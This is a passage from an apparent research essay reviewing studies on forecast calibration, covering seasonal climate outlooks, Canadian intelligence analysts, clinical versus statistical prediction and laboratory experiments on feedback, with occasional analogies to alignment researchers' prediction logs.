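Slow feedback may have made this harder to notice, since a forecast for a season that begins a year from now takes about fifteen months to resolve. But slowness can't be the main explanation, because forecasts for the next calendar month resolved in about six weeks and had a similar bias. They gave warm months an average probability of 34%, and warm months occurred about 44% of the time. The small number of independent outcomes was probably the larger problem. Each map usually had three or fewer major features,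 so the 102 areas provided far fewer than 102 independent outcomes, and a run of warm years could have looked like bad luck.

The temperature outlooks still discriminated well. Warm seasons were more common when forecasters had given them a higher chance, even many months ahead. At the shortest lead time, the frequency of warm seasons rose by nearly two percentage points for each point increase in the forecast probability. The forecasters knew something useful about which seasons would be warm, but they were too timid in stating it and started from the wrong average. Many of the rainfall outlooks had little or no discrimination, so no correction could have made them useful.

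Alignment researchers are likely to have the same trouble with base rates. The share of experiments that worked on last year's models, or the usual yearly gain on a benchmark, can go out of date faster than climate records did.

### Analysts who seldom see a score

Intelligence analysts forecast wars, elections and alliances, but they seldom find out how accurate they have been overall. Kelly and Mandel, who tested a calibration course on Canadian analysts, note that any performance feedback analysts get is neither timely nor comprehensive, and that they may get none. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, give several reasons. Analysts rarely state probabilities as numbers, agencies don't routinely track what happened, and some people in the profession may be nervous about what a scorecard would show.

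Alan Barnes created a rare exception in the division he ran, which covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. As his co-author David Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options, Barnes gave the division a fixed list of phrases and assigned each a probability, so that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The division recorded the numbers but left them out of its finished reports. Barnes also began tracking how the forecasts turned out.

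Mandel and Barnes collected every judgement in the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011. Of 3,881 judgements by 15 analysts, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those gave a numerical probability. Two outside experts judged what had happened. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. After these and some smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

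The analysts did remarkably well. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score splits into the same three parts as for the researcher with twenty predictions:

0.074 = 0.016 − 0.182 + 0.240

The Brier score again breaks down into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, and discrimination removed about three quarters of the uncertainty. Counting the unclear outcomes as partly or half true raised the score only to 0.090, so the result did not depend on leaving them out.

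Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence. Things the analysts called likely happened more often than they said, and things they called unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was worse on the harder questions, where the typical gap was about 11 points, compared with 4 on the easier ones. In most studies, by contrast, people become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and that they grew more cautious when the stakes were high.

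In a reply, *Judging political judgment* (2014), the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers questioned whether analysts in general are this good. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts had found overconfidence and much weaker discrimination. They pointed out that those experts were anonymous and that many of their forecasts looked five years or more ahead. The Canadian analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 96% of which covered less than a year. The Canadian questions may also have been easy. More than half of the forecasts earned a nearly perfect Brier score, and the experts who rated the questions' difficulty did so after the fact, when hindsight could have misled them.

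In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. They converted the forecasts' verbal probabilities into numbers and again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. They found no support for easy topics as the explanation, partly because the most authoritative judgements in the reports did as well as the rest. These results are better evidence against the objection about easy questions than against the one about short horizons.

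The Canadian record is good evidence that people can be calibrated without regular feedback, though some argue otherwise. The analysts knew their subjects, followed the news and had to justify their forecasts, and that was apparently enough to make them fairly well calibrated without systematic scores. Performance feedback might still have helped, because this kind of steady bias is hard to see one case at a time. If an analyst says 75% and turns out to be right, that result alone doesn't show whether 90% would have been a better forecast.

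The Canadian record doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary everywhere. It comes from one division with an unusual director, where managers and colleagues reviewed each forecast before it went out. A 1975 study cited by Kelly and Mandel found that US analysts were slightly overconfident about military events. The Canadian practice of attaching a number to every probability phrase may itself have encouraged careful thinking. If so, keeping the record helped through accountability long before anyone calculated a score.

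### Correcting the numbers by formula

Mandel and Barnes then tested whether a formula could remove the underconfidence. If f is the analyst's probability, the corrected probability is

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power a. The formula pushes probabilities away from 50% when a is more than 1, and towards 50% when a is less than 1. The best value of a for these analysts was 2.2. With that value, a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes about 11 to 1, or 92%. A forecast of 60% becomes 71%, and a forecast of 50% stays at 50%.

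The correction reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Under the Brier formula, that would lower the score from 0.074 to about 0.060. Mandel and Barnes also made a version that used only values on the division's existing scale, changing 60% to 75%, 75% to 90%, and 90% to 100%. Its typical error was almost as low, at 4.6 points, but few people would want to present a 90% judgment to a prime minister as a certainty.

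Someone else could have applied the correction to the forecasts before the report was finished, without the analysts seeing their scores. This may be the easiest improvement for a lab that keeps records of its researchers' predictions.

The formula must suit the forecaster. The researcher whose 90% predictions came true 70% of the time would need a value of about 0.39, which pulls 90% down to 70%. But the same value would also lower that researcher's 60% predictions, which were already accurate, to 54%. A curve with a single setting can't fix an error that occurs only at high confidence, and a more flexible curve would need more data than most researchers have. Mandel and Barnes warn against corrections based on small sets of forecasts, and advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the formula. Mandel and Barnes also chose and tested the value of 2.2 on the same 1,514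 forecasts, which tends to make a formula look more accurate than it is. Officials who know that a source is underconfident may already be adjusting its forecasts, so they would need to be told to stop.

A correction also relies on the future resembling the past. Wilks calculated a linear correction for the seasonal outlooks that raised a 40% chance of a warm season to about 58%. It would have improved the 1995–98 forecasts a great deal. But much of the adjustment compensated for four unusually warm years, and if the next four had been cool, it would have made the forecasts worse.

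## Clinical judgement compared with statistical formulas

Mandel and Barnes used a formula to adjust probabilities that analysts had already given. For about a century, researchers have also tested formulas that make the entire prediction, mostly against psychologists and doctors. These clinicians are a good group for studying what people learn from practice, because they may see hundreds of cases but are seldom told how often they were right.

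### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better from the same facts about a person. The facts might be test scores, a criminal record or a nurse's note that a patient is withdrawn. The clinician thinks them over, perhaps discussing them with colleagues, before reaching a conclusion. The formula combines them by a fixed rule, a method called mechanical prediction, so anyone who applies it gets the same answer. Meehl was comparing only ways of combining facts, and the facts given to a formula can include a clinician's impressions.

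*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes several of the early studies. In one of them, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

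A 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used an aptitude test and high-school grades. The counsellors had the same information, plus several more tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

The widest gap was in a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, which used a 30-item scale to predict how well each patient would do. According to Grove and Meehl, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' own impressions, so the psychiatrists had noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly.

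By 1954, Meehl had found about 20 comparisons of clinical judgement with statistical formulas. The formula did at least as well in all but one, and that one later turned out to be a tie.

### Two large reviews

William Grove and colleagues later searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared the two methods on health or human behaviour. They found 136, covering diagnoses, treatment outcomes, success in training, parole violations and bankruptcies. They left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hard cases while the formula had to predict them all. They counted a study as favouring one method only if its advantage was at least about as large as being right 60% of the time instead of 50%.

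Grove and Meehl report that, by that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly tied in 64. In the full analysis, which Grove and colleagues published in 2000, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, so they don't identify a kind of case that clinicians predict better.

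In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, drawn from 56 years of research. Formulas were again somewhat more accurate, and in the most rigorous set of studies the advantage was 13%. That appears to be a relative gain, equivalent to being right 53% of the time instead of 47%. The advantage varied with the outcome being predicted, the type of formula and how much information the clinicians had.

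### Whether the contest was fair

In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have more than the clinicians. This counts against many clinicians' suspicion that the researchers had denied them the information they normally use. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included a clinical interview.

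The formulas' success is unlikely to be explained by researchers choosing one convenient kind of target, because *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes comparisons in ten areas, from parole to heart attacks. But the range of targets is still limited. Building a statistical formula usually takes many similar past cases with known outcomes, so these studies don't show how experts would do on a question that nobody has faced before. And in the few studies that have compared rules for diagnosing physical illness with doctors' own judgement, the rules were rarely better.

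The formulas' average advantage is also small. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. Even if cost is ignored, the ties are surprising evidence about what experience teaches. In about half of the studies, clinicians with training, practice and usually extra information only matched a formula, sometimes a very crude one.

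A better argument for clinicians is that they can notice a rare but decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a formula that puts a professor's chance of going to the cinema on Friday at 84%. If the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that clinicians often find such facts. When a clinician and a formula agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not.

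Grove and Meehl concede that this argument doesn't rule out justified exceptions. Perhaps most disagreements with the formula happen because clinicians weigh ordinary facts inconsistently, and those errors mask a smaller number of cases in which the clinician is right to disagree. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. Clinicians could do so by recording each time they overruled the formula, and why, and later checking whether they were right.

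### Experience and confidence

Experienced clinicians are only slightly more accurate than less experienced ones, which suggests that practice does little to teach them to predict. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that the judgement of those with more experience or education was better by 0.12 standard deviations. A difference of that size would make the average experienced clinician more accurate than about 55% of the less experienced ones. Research from 1997 to 2010 on another 6,685 clinicians found a similar difference, 0.16.

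Clinicians may learn faster at the start than these averages show, because many of the studies compared people who all had some training. A 1988 study compared people with no clinical experience to people with a great deal of it and found a difference of 1.71 standard deviations, one of the largest in the review. Clinicians might learn a lot in their first years, perhaps from teachers and textbooks, and very little from the cases they see after that.

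Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians rated how sure they were, and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. If clinicians were right half of the time overall, a correlation of that size would mean they were right about 57% of the time in the more confident half of their judgements and 43% in the less confident half.

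Miller and colleagues present this correlation between confidence and accuracy as evidence of better calibration than earlier writers had assumed, but a correlation is closer to a measure of discrimination. Clinicians whose confidence rises and falls with their accuracy can still be far too confident in all their judgements. The correlation was weakest in studies where clinicians made repeated judgements, which does not support the idea that making many predictions is enough to improve calibration.

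Aiyer, Higham and Yeung looked at calibration more directly in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*. They found 33 studies that compared clinicians' confidence in a diagnosis with their accuracy. The two often didn't match, whatever the clinicians' experience, although experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence. In another study they reviewed, clinicians became more confident when given additional information about a patient, even though it had no diagnostic value.

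### Why practice teaches so little

Dawes, Faust and Meehl's explanation, published in *Science* in 1989, was that clinicians often never find out what happened to their patients, which they need to know to learn which signs predict an outcome. A psychologist who advises a court, for example, may not hear of the defendant again. The outcomes that clinicians do see can mislead them, partly because their own decisions affect those outcomes.

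Clinicians also see an unrepresentative set of people. Suppose half of the delinquent teenagers a psychologist examines have slightly abnormal brain-wave recordings, and so do half of all other teenagers. Such recordings then don't help predict delinquency. But a psychologist who examines only delinquents will never find that out. The psychologist may well conclude that the recordings are a sign of delinquency, and examining more delinquents would make this false pattern look better established.

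A log of the psychologist's own cases would not solve this problem, because it would contain only delinquents. An alignment researcher who examines only models that have misbehaved has the same problem. If most of those models gave inconsistent answers beforehand, the researcher might treat inconsistency as a warning sign without checking how common it is in models that behave well.

A formula avoids some of these difficulties because its builders must first collect outcomes, ideally for a representative group. Fitting the formula to those outcomes then gives little or no weight to signs that don't predict them. The finished formula also gives the same result for identical cases, while a clinician may weigh the same symptom differently from one day to the next.

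Missing outcomes can't explain every error. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, physicians examined 1,531 patients with coughs and estimated each one's chance of having pneumonia. Chest X-rays then showed who had it. Among the patients whose chance the physicians put at nearly 90%, only about 20% had pneumonia.

Doctors who strongly suspect pneumonia normally order an X-ray and soon see the result, so these physicians had presumably seen many clear X-rays from patients they had felt fairly sure had pneumonia. But doctors don't usually write down a probability before the X-ray, so they have no number to compare with the results. Missing a case can also be far worse than taking an unnecessary X-ray, which may justify ordering one when the chance of pneumonia is 20%, but doesn't justify calling that chance 90%. A clinic that had recorded the physicians' estimates and the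 X-ray results could correct for this error by treating their 90% as 20%.

### Two studies in which therapists wrote down predictions

In a 2005 study by Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, therapists at a university counselling centre predicted which of about 550 clients would be worse off by the end of treatment. The researchers told the therapists beforehand that about 8% of clients usually get worse. The therapists named only three clients, one of whom was among the 40 who did get worse.

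The researchers also tried a rule that compared each client's scores on a regularly repeated questionnaire with the progress expected of someone who had started at the same level. It flagged most of the clients who got worse, but it also flagged clients who didn't.

The percentage of correct predictions is a bad way to compare therapists with formulas. The therapists were right about 509 of 550 clients, or 93%, but assuming that nobody would get worse would have been just as accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule catches 36 of the 40 clients who got worse and wrongly flags 15% of the others. It would raise about 77 false alarms and be right only 85% of the time, but it would be much more useful than the therapists' predictions if a false alarm leads to nothing more than a second look at the client. People who watch for rare but serious failures in AI systems also have to choose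 between catching more failures and raising fewer false alarms.

Ignorance of the base rate probably doesn't explain the therapists' optimism, since the researchers had told them what it was. They may have known that some clients get worse without believing it of any particular client of their own. The study collected only one round of predictions, so it can't show whether seeing the results would have made the therapists less optimistic.

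*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (Pontén, Flygare and colleagues, 2024) found less difference between people and formulas. In Sweden, 15 clinicians met teenagers who had been injuring themselves, predicted whether each would have stopped a month after a 12-week online treatment, and said how confident they were. Of their 131 predictions, 63% were right. A machine-learning model that used the same background information was right 67% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Predicting that every patient would stop would have been right 49% of the time.

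The clinicians were again too hopeful. They expected 61% of the patients to stop, but about half did. They also predicted that 98% would improve on a broader measure. Their confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy, and adding their predictions to the model did not make it more accurate. The estimate of the model's accuracy is a little uncertain, because the sample was too small to set aside a separate group of patients for testing.

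The clinicians recorded a prediction and a confidence level each time, but their accuracy did not improve as they predicted and treated more patients. The study does not show whether regular feedback would have helped, because Pontén and colleagues do not report telling the clinicians how their predictions had turned out. The outcomes also came slowly. Patients who started treatment at once had no result until about four months after the prediction, and those in the comparison group started treatment six months later. The clinicians averaged about nine predictions each, too few to reveal anything but a very large error.

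### Records that build rules

Grove and Meehl call clinical experience "only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence". They suggest that clinics have a trainee or a clerk tally the hits and misses of predictions while everyone else works as usual. After a few hundred cases, a clinic would know whether a formula developed elsewhere works for its own patients, and could build a new one if it does not. They also say that clinicians who believe they can beat the formula should have a track record to prove it.

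A record of judgements can help people build a formula even before any outcomes are known. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that psychologist's judgement from a patient's scores. The formulas were fitted without the patients' actual diagnoses, but they were generally more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. They kept each psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and removed the day-to-day inconsistency.

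Fitting a formula to a researcher's own judgements could suit alignment research, where outcomes are often late. A researcher who judges whether safety methods will work on larger models could record each judgement along with the facts behind it, such as the size of the effect in a small model and the number of models tested. With enough judgements, a colleague could fit the formula without waiting years for the results. The formula would make the researcher's judgements more consistent, but it would also copy any steady bias, such as overestimating how well methods will work on larger models. Correcting that bias would require comparing the predictions with outcomes.

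Most of the studies behind these reviews were not designed to test whether keeping a record improves the judgement of the person who keeps it. They compare clinicians with formulas, or experienced clinicians with newer ones. A direct test would compare clinicians who see their own results with similar clinicians who do not. Aiyer and colleagues cite two studies in which feedback during a training period improved the calibration of medical diagnoses, so clinicians may be able to learn from their results when someone shows those results to them.

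## Laboratory experiments on feedback and confidence

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments, mostly with students answering quiz questions, in which some people see their results and others do not. Typically, the student picks which of two cities has more people and gives a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the choice is right. The experimenter already has the answers, so nobody has to wait for an outcome.

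### One round of feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people unusually intensive feedback on their performance. In their first experiment, each person attended 11 sessions and answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each. After every session, they saw a graph of their calibration and several scores, and spent five to ten minutes discussing them with an experimenter. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result.

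The benefits of the training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. This failure to carry over even between some laboratory tasks is another reason to doubt that scoring short-range predictions improves long-range ones.

Some of the benefit may have lasted. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), the same two psychologists retested 15 of the people they had trained three to twelve months earlier, along with 12 untrained people. The untrained group was about 6 points overconfident on average, and the trained group was 3 points underconfident. Untrained people said they were 100% certain on 22% of the questions and were wrong on 15% of those. Trained people claimed certainty less than half as often and were wrong on 4% of the questions where they did.

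But the trained people were no better at telling when a question was hard. For every 10-point difference in accuracy between the easier and harder questions, average confidence differed by only 3 points among trained people, compared with 3.7 among untrained people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore warned that the trained group might just have been lucky. The group got about two thirds of the questions right, as it had at the end of training, so the level of confidence it had learned happened to suit the new test.

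The experiment also included eight people who had read the research on overconfidence, among them Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. All eight were underconfident, by 7 points on average, apparently because they were so determined to avoid overconfidence. They did adjust better to difficulty, changing their confidence by 6 points for each 10-point change in accuracy. Still, their overall calibration was no better than that of people who had never heard of the problem.

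### Separating the kinds of feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people several kinds of performance feedback at once, while Benson and Önkal tested each kind separately. Participants predicted the winners of 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions, and received feedback before each of the last three. One group got outcome feedback, which listed their earlier predictions beside the game scores. The others got performance feedback on either their calibration, their discrimination, or a different breakdown of the Brier score.

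Only the calibration feedback clearly helped. It improved calibration in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Telling people how well they discriminated did not make them discriminate better, presumably because people can't work out from a low score which team will win. Performance feedback also led people to switch from probabilities like 73% to round ones like 70%, and those who got calibration or discrimination feedback used fewer different probabilities.

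Outcome feedback had very little effect, and its effects were mixed. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022) reports that people who received it became less overconfident over four weeks, but their calibration and Brier scores got worse. The study had no group without feedback, so practice alone might have produced either change.

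Stone and Opel did include such a group in their experiment with art slides. They tested 84 students on 100 slides, gave each student one kind of training or none, and tested them on another 100. Each student in the performance feedback group spent two to five minutes with an experimenter, who explained the student's calibration graph and advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. The student then had to repeat the advice and kept the graph for the second test. The environmental feedback group heard a half-hour lecture on art history. The table gives the results for the harder half of the slides.

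| Training | Correct answers | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph and advice | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| None | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Overconfidence fell more in the graph group than in the untrained group, which improved slightly, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The graph group still scored worse than they would have by answering 50% for every slide, which earns 0.25. The lecture group beat 0.25 despite remaining badly overconfident, because they had learned something about art. An alignment team with one afternoon to improve its forecasts may gain more from studying why past experiments worked than from studying its calibration chart.

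The students who saw their graphs became less overconfident mainly by avoiding 0% and 100%. Most of their probabilities in the second test were between 30% and 70%. On the easier slides, where they had been only 4 points overconfident, they became 2 points underconfident.

### Feedback that people don't use

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, found that people can see their own overconfidence on a graph without changing their behavior. Their participants played lawyers guessing whether prospective jurors supported assisted suicide for the terminally ill. The jurors were real survey respondents, described by five facts such as age and churchgoing. Many participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right in about 74% of these cases.

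In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors, with or without learning each juror's real opinion, and then 60 more without feedback. Outcome feedback made no difference to their overconfidence on the final 60, which was 11 to 15 points in every group, but it did make them more modest afterwards about their overall performance. Students who had used the equation estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. Those who had received no feedback said 61% and those who had received it said 49%. The true figure was about 25% for both groups.

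In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes gave some of the 148 paid participants a bar chart comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, and asked them whether they were overconfident. This had no detectable effect. They suspected that the participants had dismissed the chart or forgotten it.

The third experiment, with 75 students, made the chart harder to ignore. Students had to recall their average confidence and accuracy from memory, then say whether they should raise or lower their confidence and by how much. The computer did not let them continue until they got this right. In the next test, they were 6 points overconfident, compared with 10 for students who had received no feedback.

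The improvement came, unexpectedly, from higher accuracy. Average confidence was 74% in both groups, but the students who had worked through their charts looked at the equation on 68% of cases, compared with 48% in the other group, and were right 68% of the time rather than 64%. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered confidence by 3.5 points and left accuracy unchanged. Apparently, students became more willing to use a better method once they knew how unreliable their own judgement was. For clinicians who are reluctant to trust formulas, or researchers who trust their intuition over base rates, that willingness might matter more than a small change in calibration.

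### When outcomes alone help

Niu and Harvey found a benefit from simple outcome feedback. They showed people ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country and asked them to forecast the next year's figure and estimate the probability that their forecast would be within 20% of the true one. Only one of two groups saw the true figure after each of the first ten countries. Both groups then made forecasts for ten more countries without feedback.

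Among the 87 people analysed in the first experiment, those who received no feedback overestimated inflation by an average of 0.38 percentage points, and those who received feedback by 0.22. But feedback also made forecasts more erratic, which offset this improvement, and the typical forecast missed by 0.88 points in both groups. Niu and Harvey suggest that people who see unpredictable outcomes imitate them by scattering their own forecasts more widely. Averaging many people's forecasts would remove much of this scatter, but a researcher working alone could not do that.

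Feedback reduced overconfidence too, mostly by keeping it from growing. People without feedback went from 29 points overconfident in the first ten countries to 38 in the second ten, perhaps because they assumed practice was making them better. People with feedback stayed at 24. The difference persisted after the feedback stopped, which suggests they had learned something and weren't just trying harder because they expected to see the answer. Even so, the confidence judgements of people who got feedback had a Brier score of 0.29, worse than always saying 50%.

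A second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied the amount of feedback. Those who received it only twice during the first ten forecasts improved as much as those who received it ten times.

Niu and Harvey argue that outcome feedback reduces overconfidence when the questions are related, such as a series of inflation forecasts, but not when they are unrelated. Related questions let people discover an error they keep repeating. Most of the earlier studies Niu and Harvey review fit this pattern, but the effect of feedback also depends on how hard the questions are. In a 1996 experiment by Subbotin, people judged which of two European countries or capitals was larger. Feedback reduced underconfidence on the easy pairs but did not reduce overconfidence on the hard ones.

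Stone and Opel suggest another explanation, which is that outcome feedback helps when it surprises people. In a 1987 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, people who learned that they had done badly on five practice questions that were harder than they looked became slightly underconfident on the next thirty. In a 1997 study, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing well. A researcher whose first few logged predictions happen to come true could become overconfident in the same way.

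### Two large experiments that found nothing

Having an experimenter train each person individually is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the training. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) gave people individual feedback by computer and compared them with an untrained group. The training lowered people's confidence in their predictions about baseball games and about whether players would go over the limit in a version of blackjack, but it improved overall calibration only in blackjack.

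Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice also report a benefit in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. In their tournament, 153 business students made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly improved calibration and accuracy. But the researchers call the study exploratory, and used statistical matching to make their comparison groups similar.

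The largest test, by contrast, found that calibration feedback did not improve calibration. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the larger of two urban areas and stated their confidence. A control group received no training. An outcome feedback group learned after each question whether they were right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. A performance feedback group also received a score for every answer and, after each block, a report of how over- or underconfident they had been. The score used Greenberg's version of the logarithmic rule, which he had designed to be easy to understand.

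Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking (willingness to consider evidence against one's own views) were better calibrated throughout, but they didn't improve more than others.

A small sample is unlikely to explain this result. Stone and Opel's feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by about half a standard deviation more than no training did. If Martin and Mandel divided their participants about equally, each group had at least 200 people, which would almost certainly have been enough to detect an effect of that size. Some of the earlier successes may have been partly due to chance, since many of the experiments were small and journals have tended to prefer positive results.

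The task doesn't explain the difference very well either. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also used general-knowledge questions, and Niu and Harvey would expect outcome feedback to work on related questions, such as comparisons of city populations. The closest precedent is Subbotin's set of hard questions about countries and capitals, and feedback failed there too.

The form of the feedback is a more plausible explanation. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff discussed each person's results with them, and Stone and Opel gave specific advice and made people repeat it. Martin and Mandel note that successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with an experienced instructor. An instructor may not be essential, since Sieck and Arkes got results by having people work out their own correction on a computer. Martin and Mandel's participants received a score and a verdict, which resembles the bar chart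 that Sieck and Arkes's participants ignored. But this is a guess, because none of these experiments varied only the form of feedback.

Software that prints a score beside each entry in a researcher's log would give roughly the feedback that failed in these two experiments. A better design would make the researcher write down, before the next prediction, how far off they have been and what they will change.

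### Learning from a cautious AI

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026), a preregistered experiment, tested a different kind of information. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell in a photograph was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. For the first 100 cells, everyone saw the right answer after each judgement. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction instead. They then took a test without help, with a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

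All three groups saw predictions from the same image-recognition model, which was right about 94% of the time. The model had been trained on human probability judgements, and its probabilities were too close to 50% for such an accurate system. One group saw these original probabilities. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

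Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their miscalibration, measured by the reliability term of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups hardly changed. The researchers also fitted a curve much like the correction for the Canadian analysts, which raised the analysts' odds to the power 2.2. For the overconfident novices, the power was about 0.29, so when they said 90%, the true chance was about 65%. After people saw the cautious AI, the power rose to about 0.55, and a stated 90% corresponded to a true chance of about 77%.

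People seem to have picked up the AI's general level of confidence, which may explain why the well-calibrated display taught them nothing about calibration. A system that is right 94% of the time should usually be very confident, but that level is too high for a novice who is right 70% of the time. Only the cautious level suited people's own ability.

The participants did not learn which cells were hard to judge. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, and discrimination improved no more for those who had seen the cautious probabilities than for the others. In an analysis they had not preregistered, the researchers used a formula to remove any general shift in confidence from everyone's judgements. The corrected judgements were only slightly more informative than before, and the groups that had seen probabilities improved no more than the others.

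The experiment had no group whose members were told to be less certain, so that advice might have worked as well as a hundred AI predictions. It also tested people within the same session, so the researchers don't know whether the effect would last or carry over to another task.

### A general shift or better judgement of cases

Most of these results look like a general shift in confidence. The improvements came suddenly and did not grow with more feedback, as one would expect if people were learning a single fact, such as "I am too sure of myself." Learning to recognise hard questions should take longer. In Niu and Harvey's experiments, feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount whether a country's inflation was easy or hard to forecast. Stone and Opel's students lowered their confidence relative to their accuracy by 8 points on the hard slides and by 6 on the easy ones, where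 they had been only 4 points overconfident and so became underconfident.

Suppose a researcher is right about 80% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, gets equal numbers of each, and states 80% confidence in every answer. Feedback shows that they are 10 points overconfident on average, so they start saying 70%. Their calibration chart is now perfect, although their confidence is 10 points too low on easy questions and 10 points too high on hard ones. If next year's questions are all hard, they will be overconfident again, and if the questions are all easy, they would have been better calibrated had they kept saying 80%.

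Adjusting recorded forecasts with a formula would have the same effect, but researchers who have learned the correction can also use it in meetings and private decisions, where nobody adjusts their numbers for them.

*The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004) is one good counterexample. Participants gave a range that would contain the next value of a series with a stated probability. They were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. They seem to have improved mainly by learning to judge how noisy each series was, rather than by making every range extremely wide. The task may have helped, because the noise was visible in the past values and participants had to think about it to choose a range.

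Outcome feedback can also improve discrimination. Baranski and Petrusic found this in 1994 when they told people after each difficult perceptual comparison whether they had been right. So people can learn to judge individual cases better, but probably only when the cases contain clues they can see and the feedback helps them connect those clues to the outcomes, which a calibration chart doesn't do.

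### Instant answers and slow fields

These experiments test feedback under conditions that are favourable in several ways. The questions have clear answers, participants learn them immediately, and later questions usually resemble earlier ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants received their first calibration graph after 200 judgements. An alignment researcher who resolves 50 predictions a year would need four years to collect as much data, and by then the models and methods would have changed. If scores on every answer don't help people in the laboratory, we have little reason to expect the same scores to work better when they arrive months late.

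Large errors in confidence may take less data to detect. Niu and Harvey's participants improved after feedback on ten forecasts, but they were overconfident by 24 points or more, an error that soon becomes obvious. Smaller errors take far more outcomes to detect, and a researcher who adjusted their confidence after every short run of bad luck would only add noise to their forecasts.

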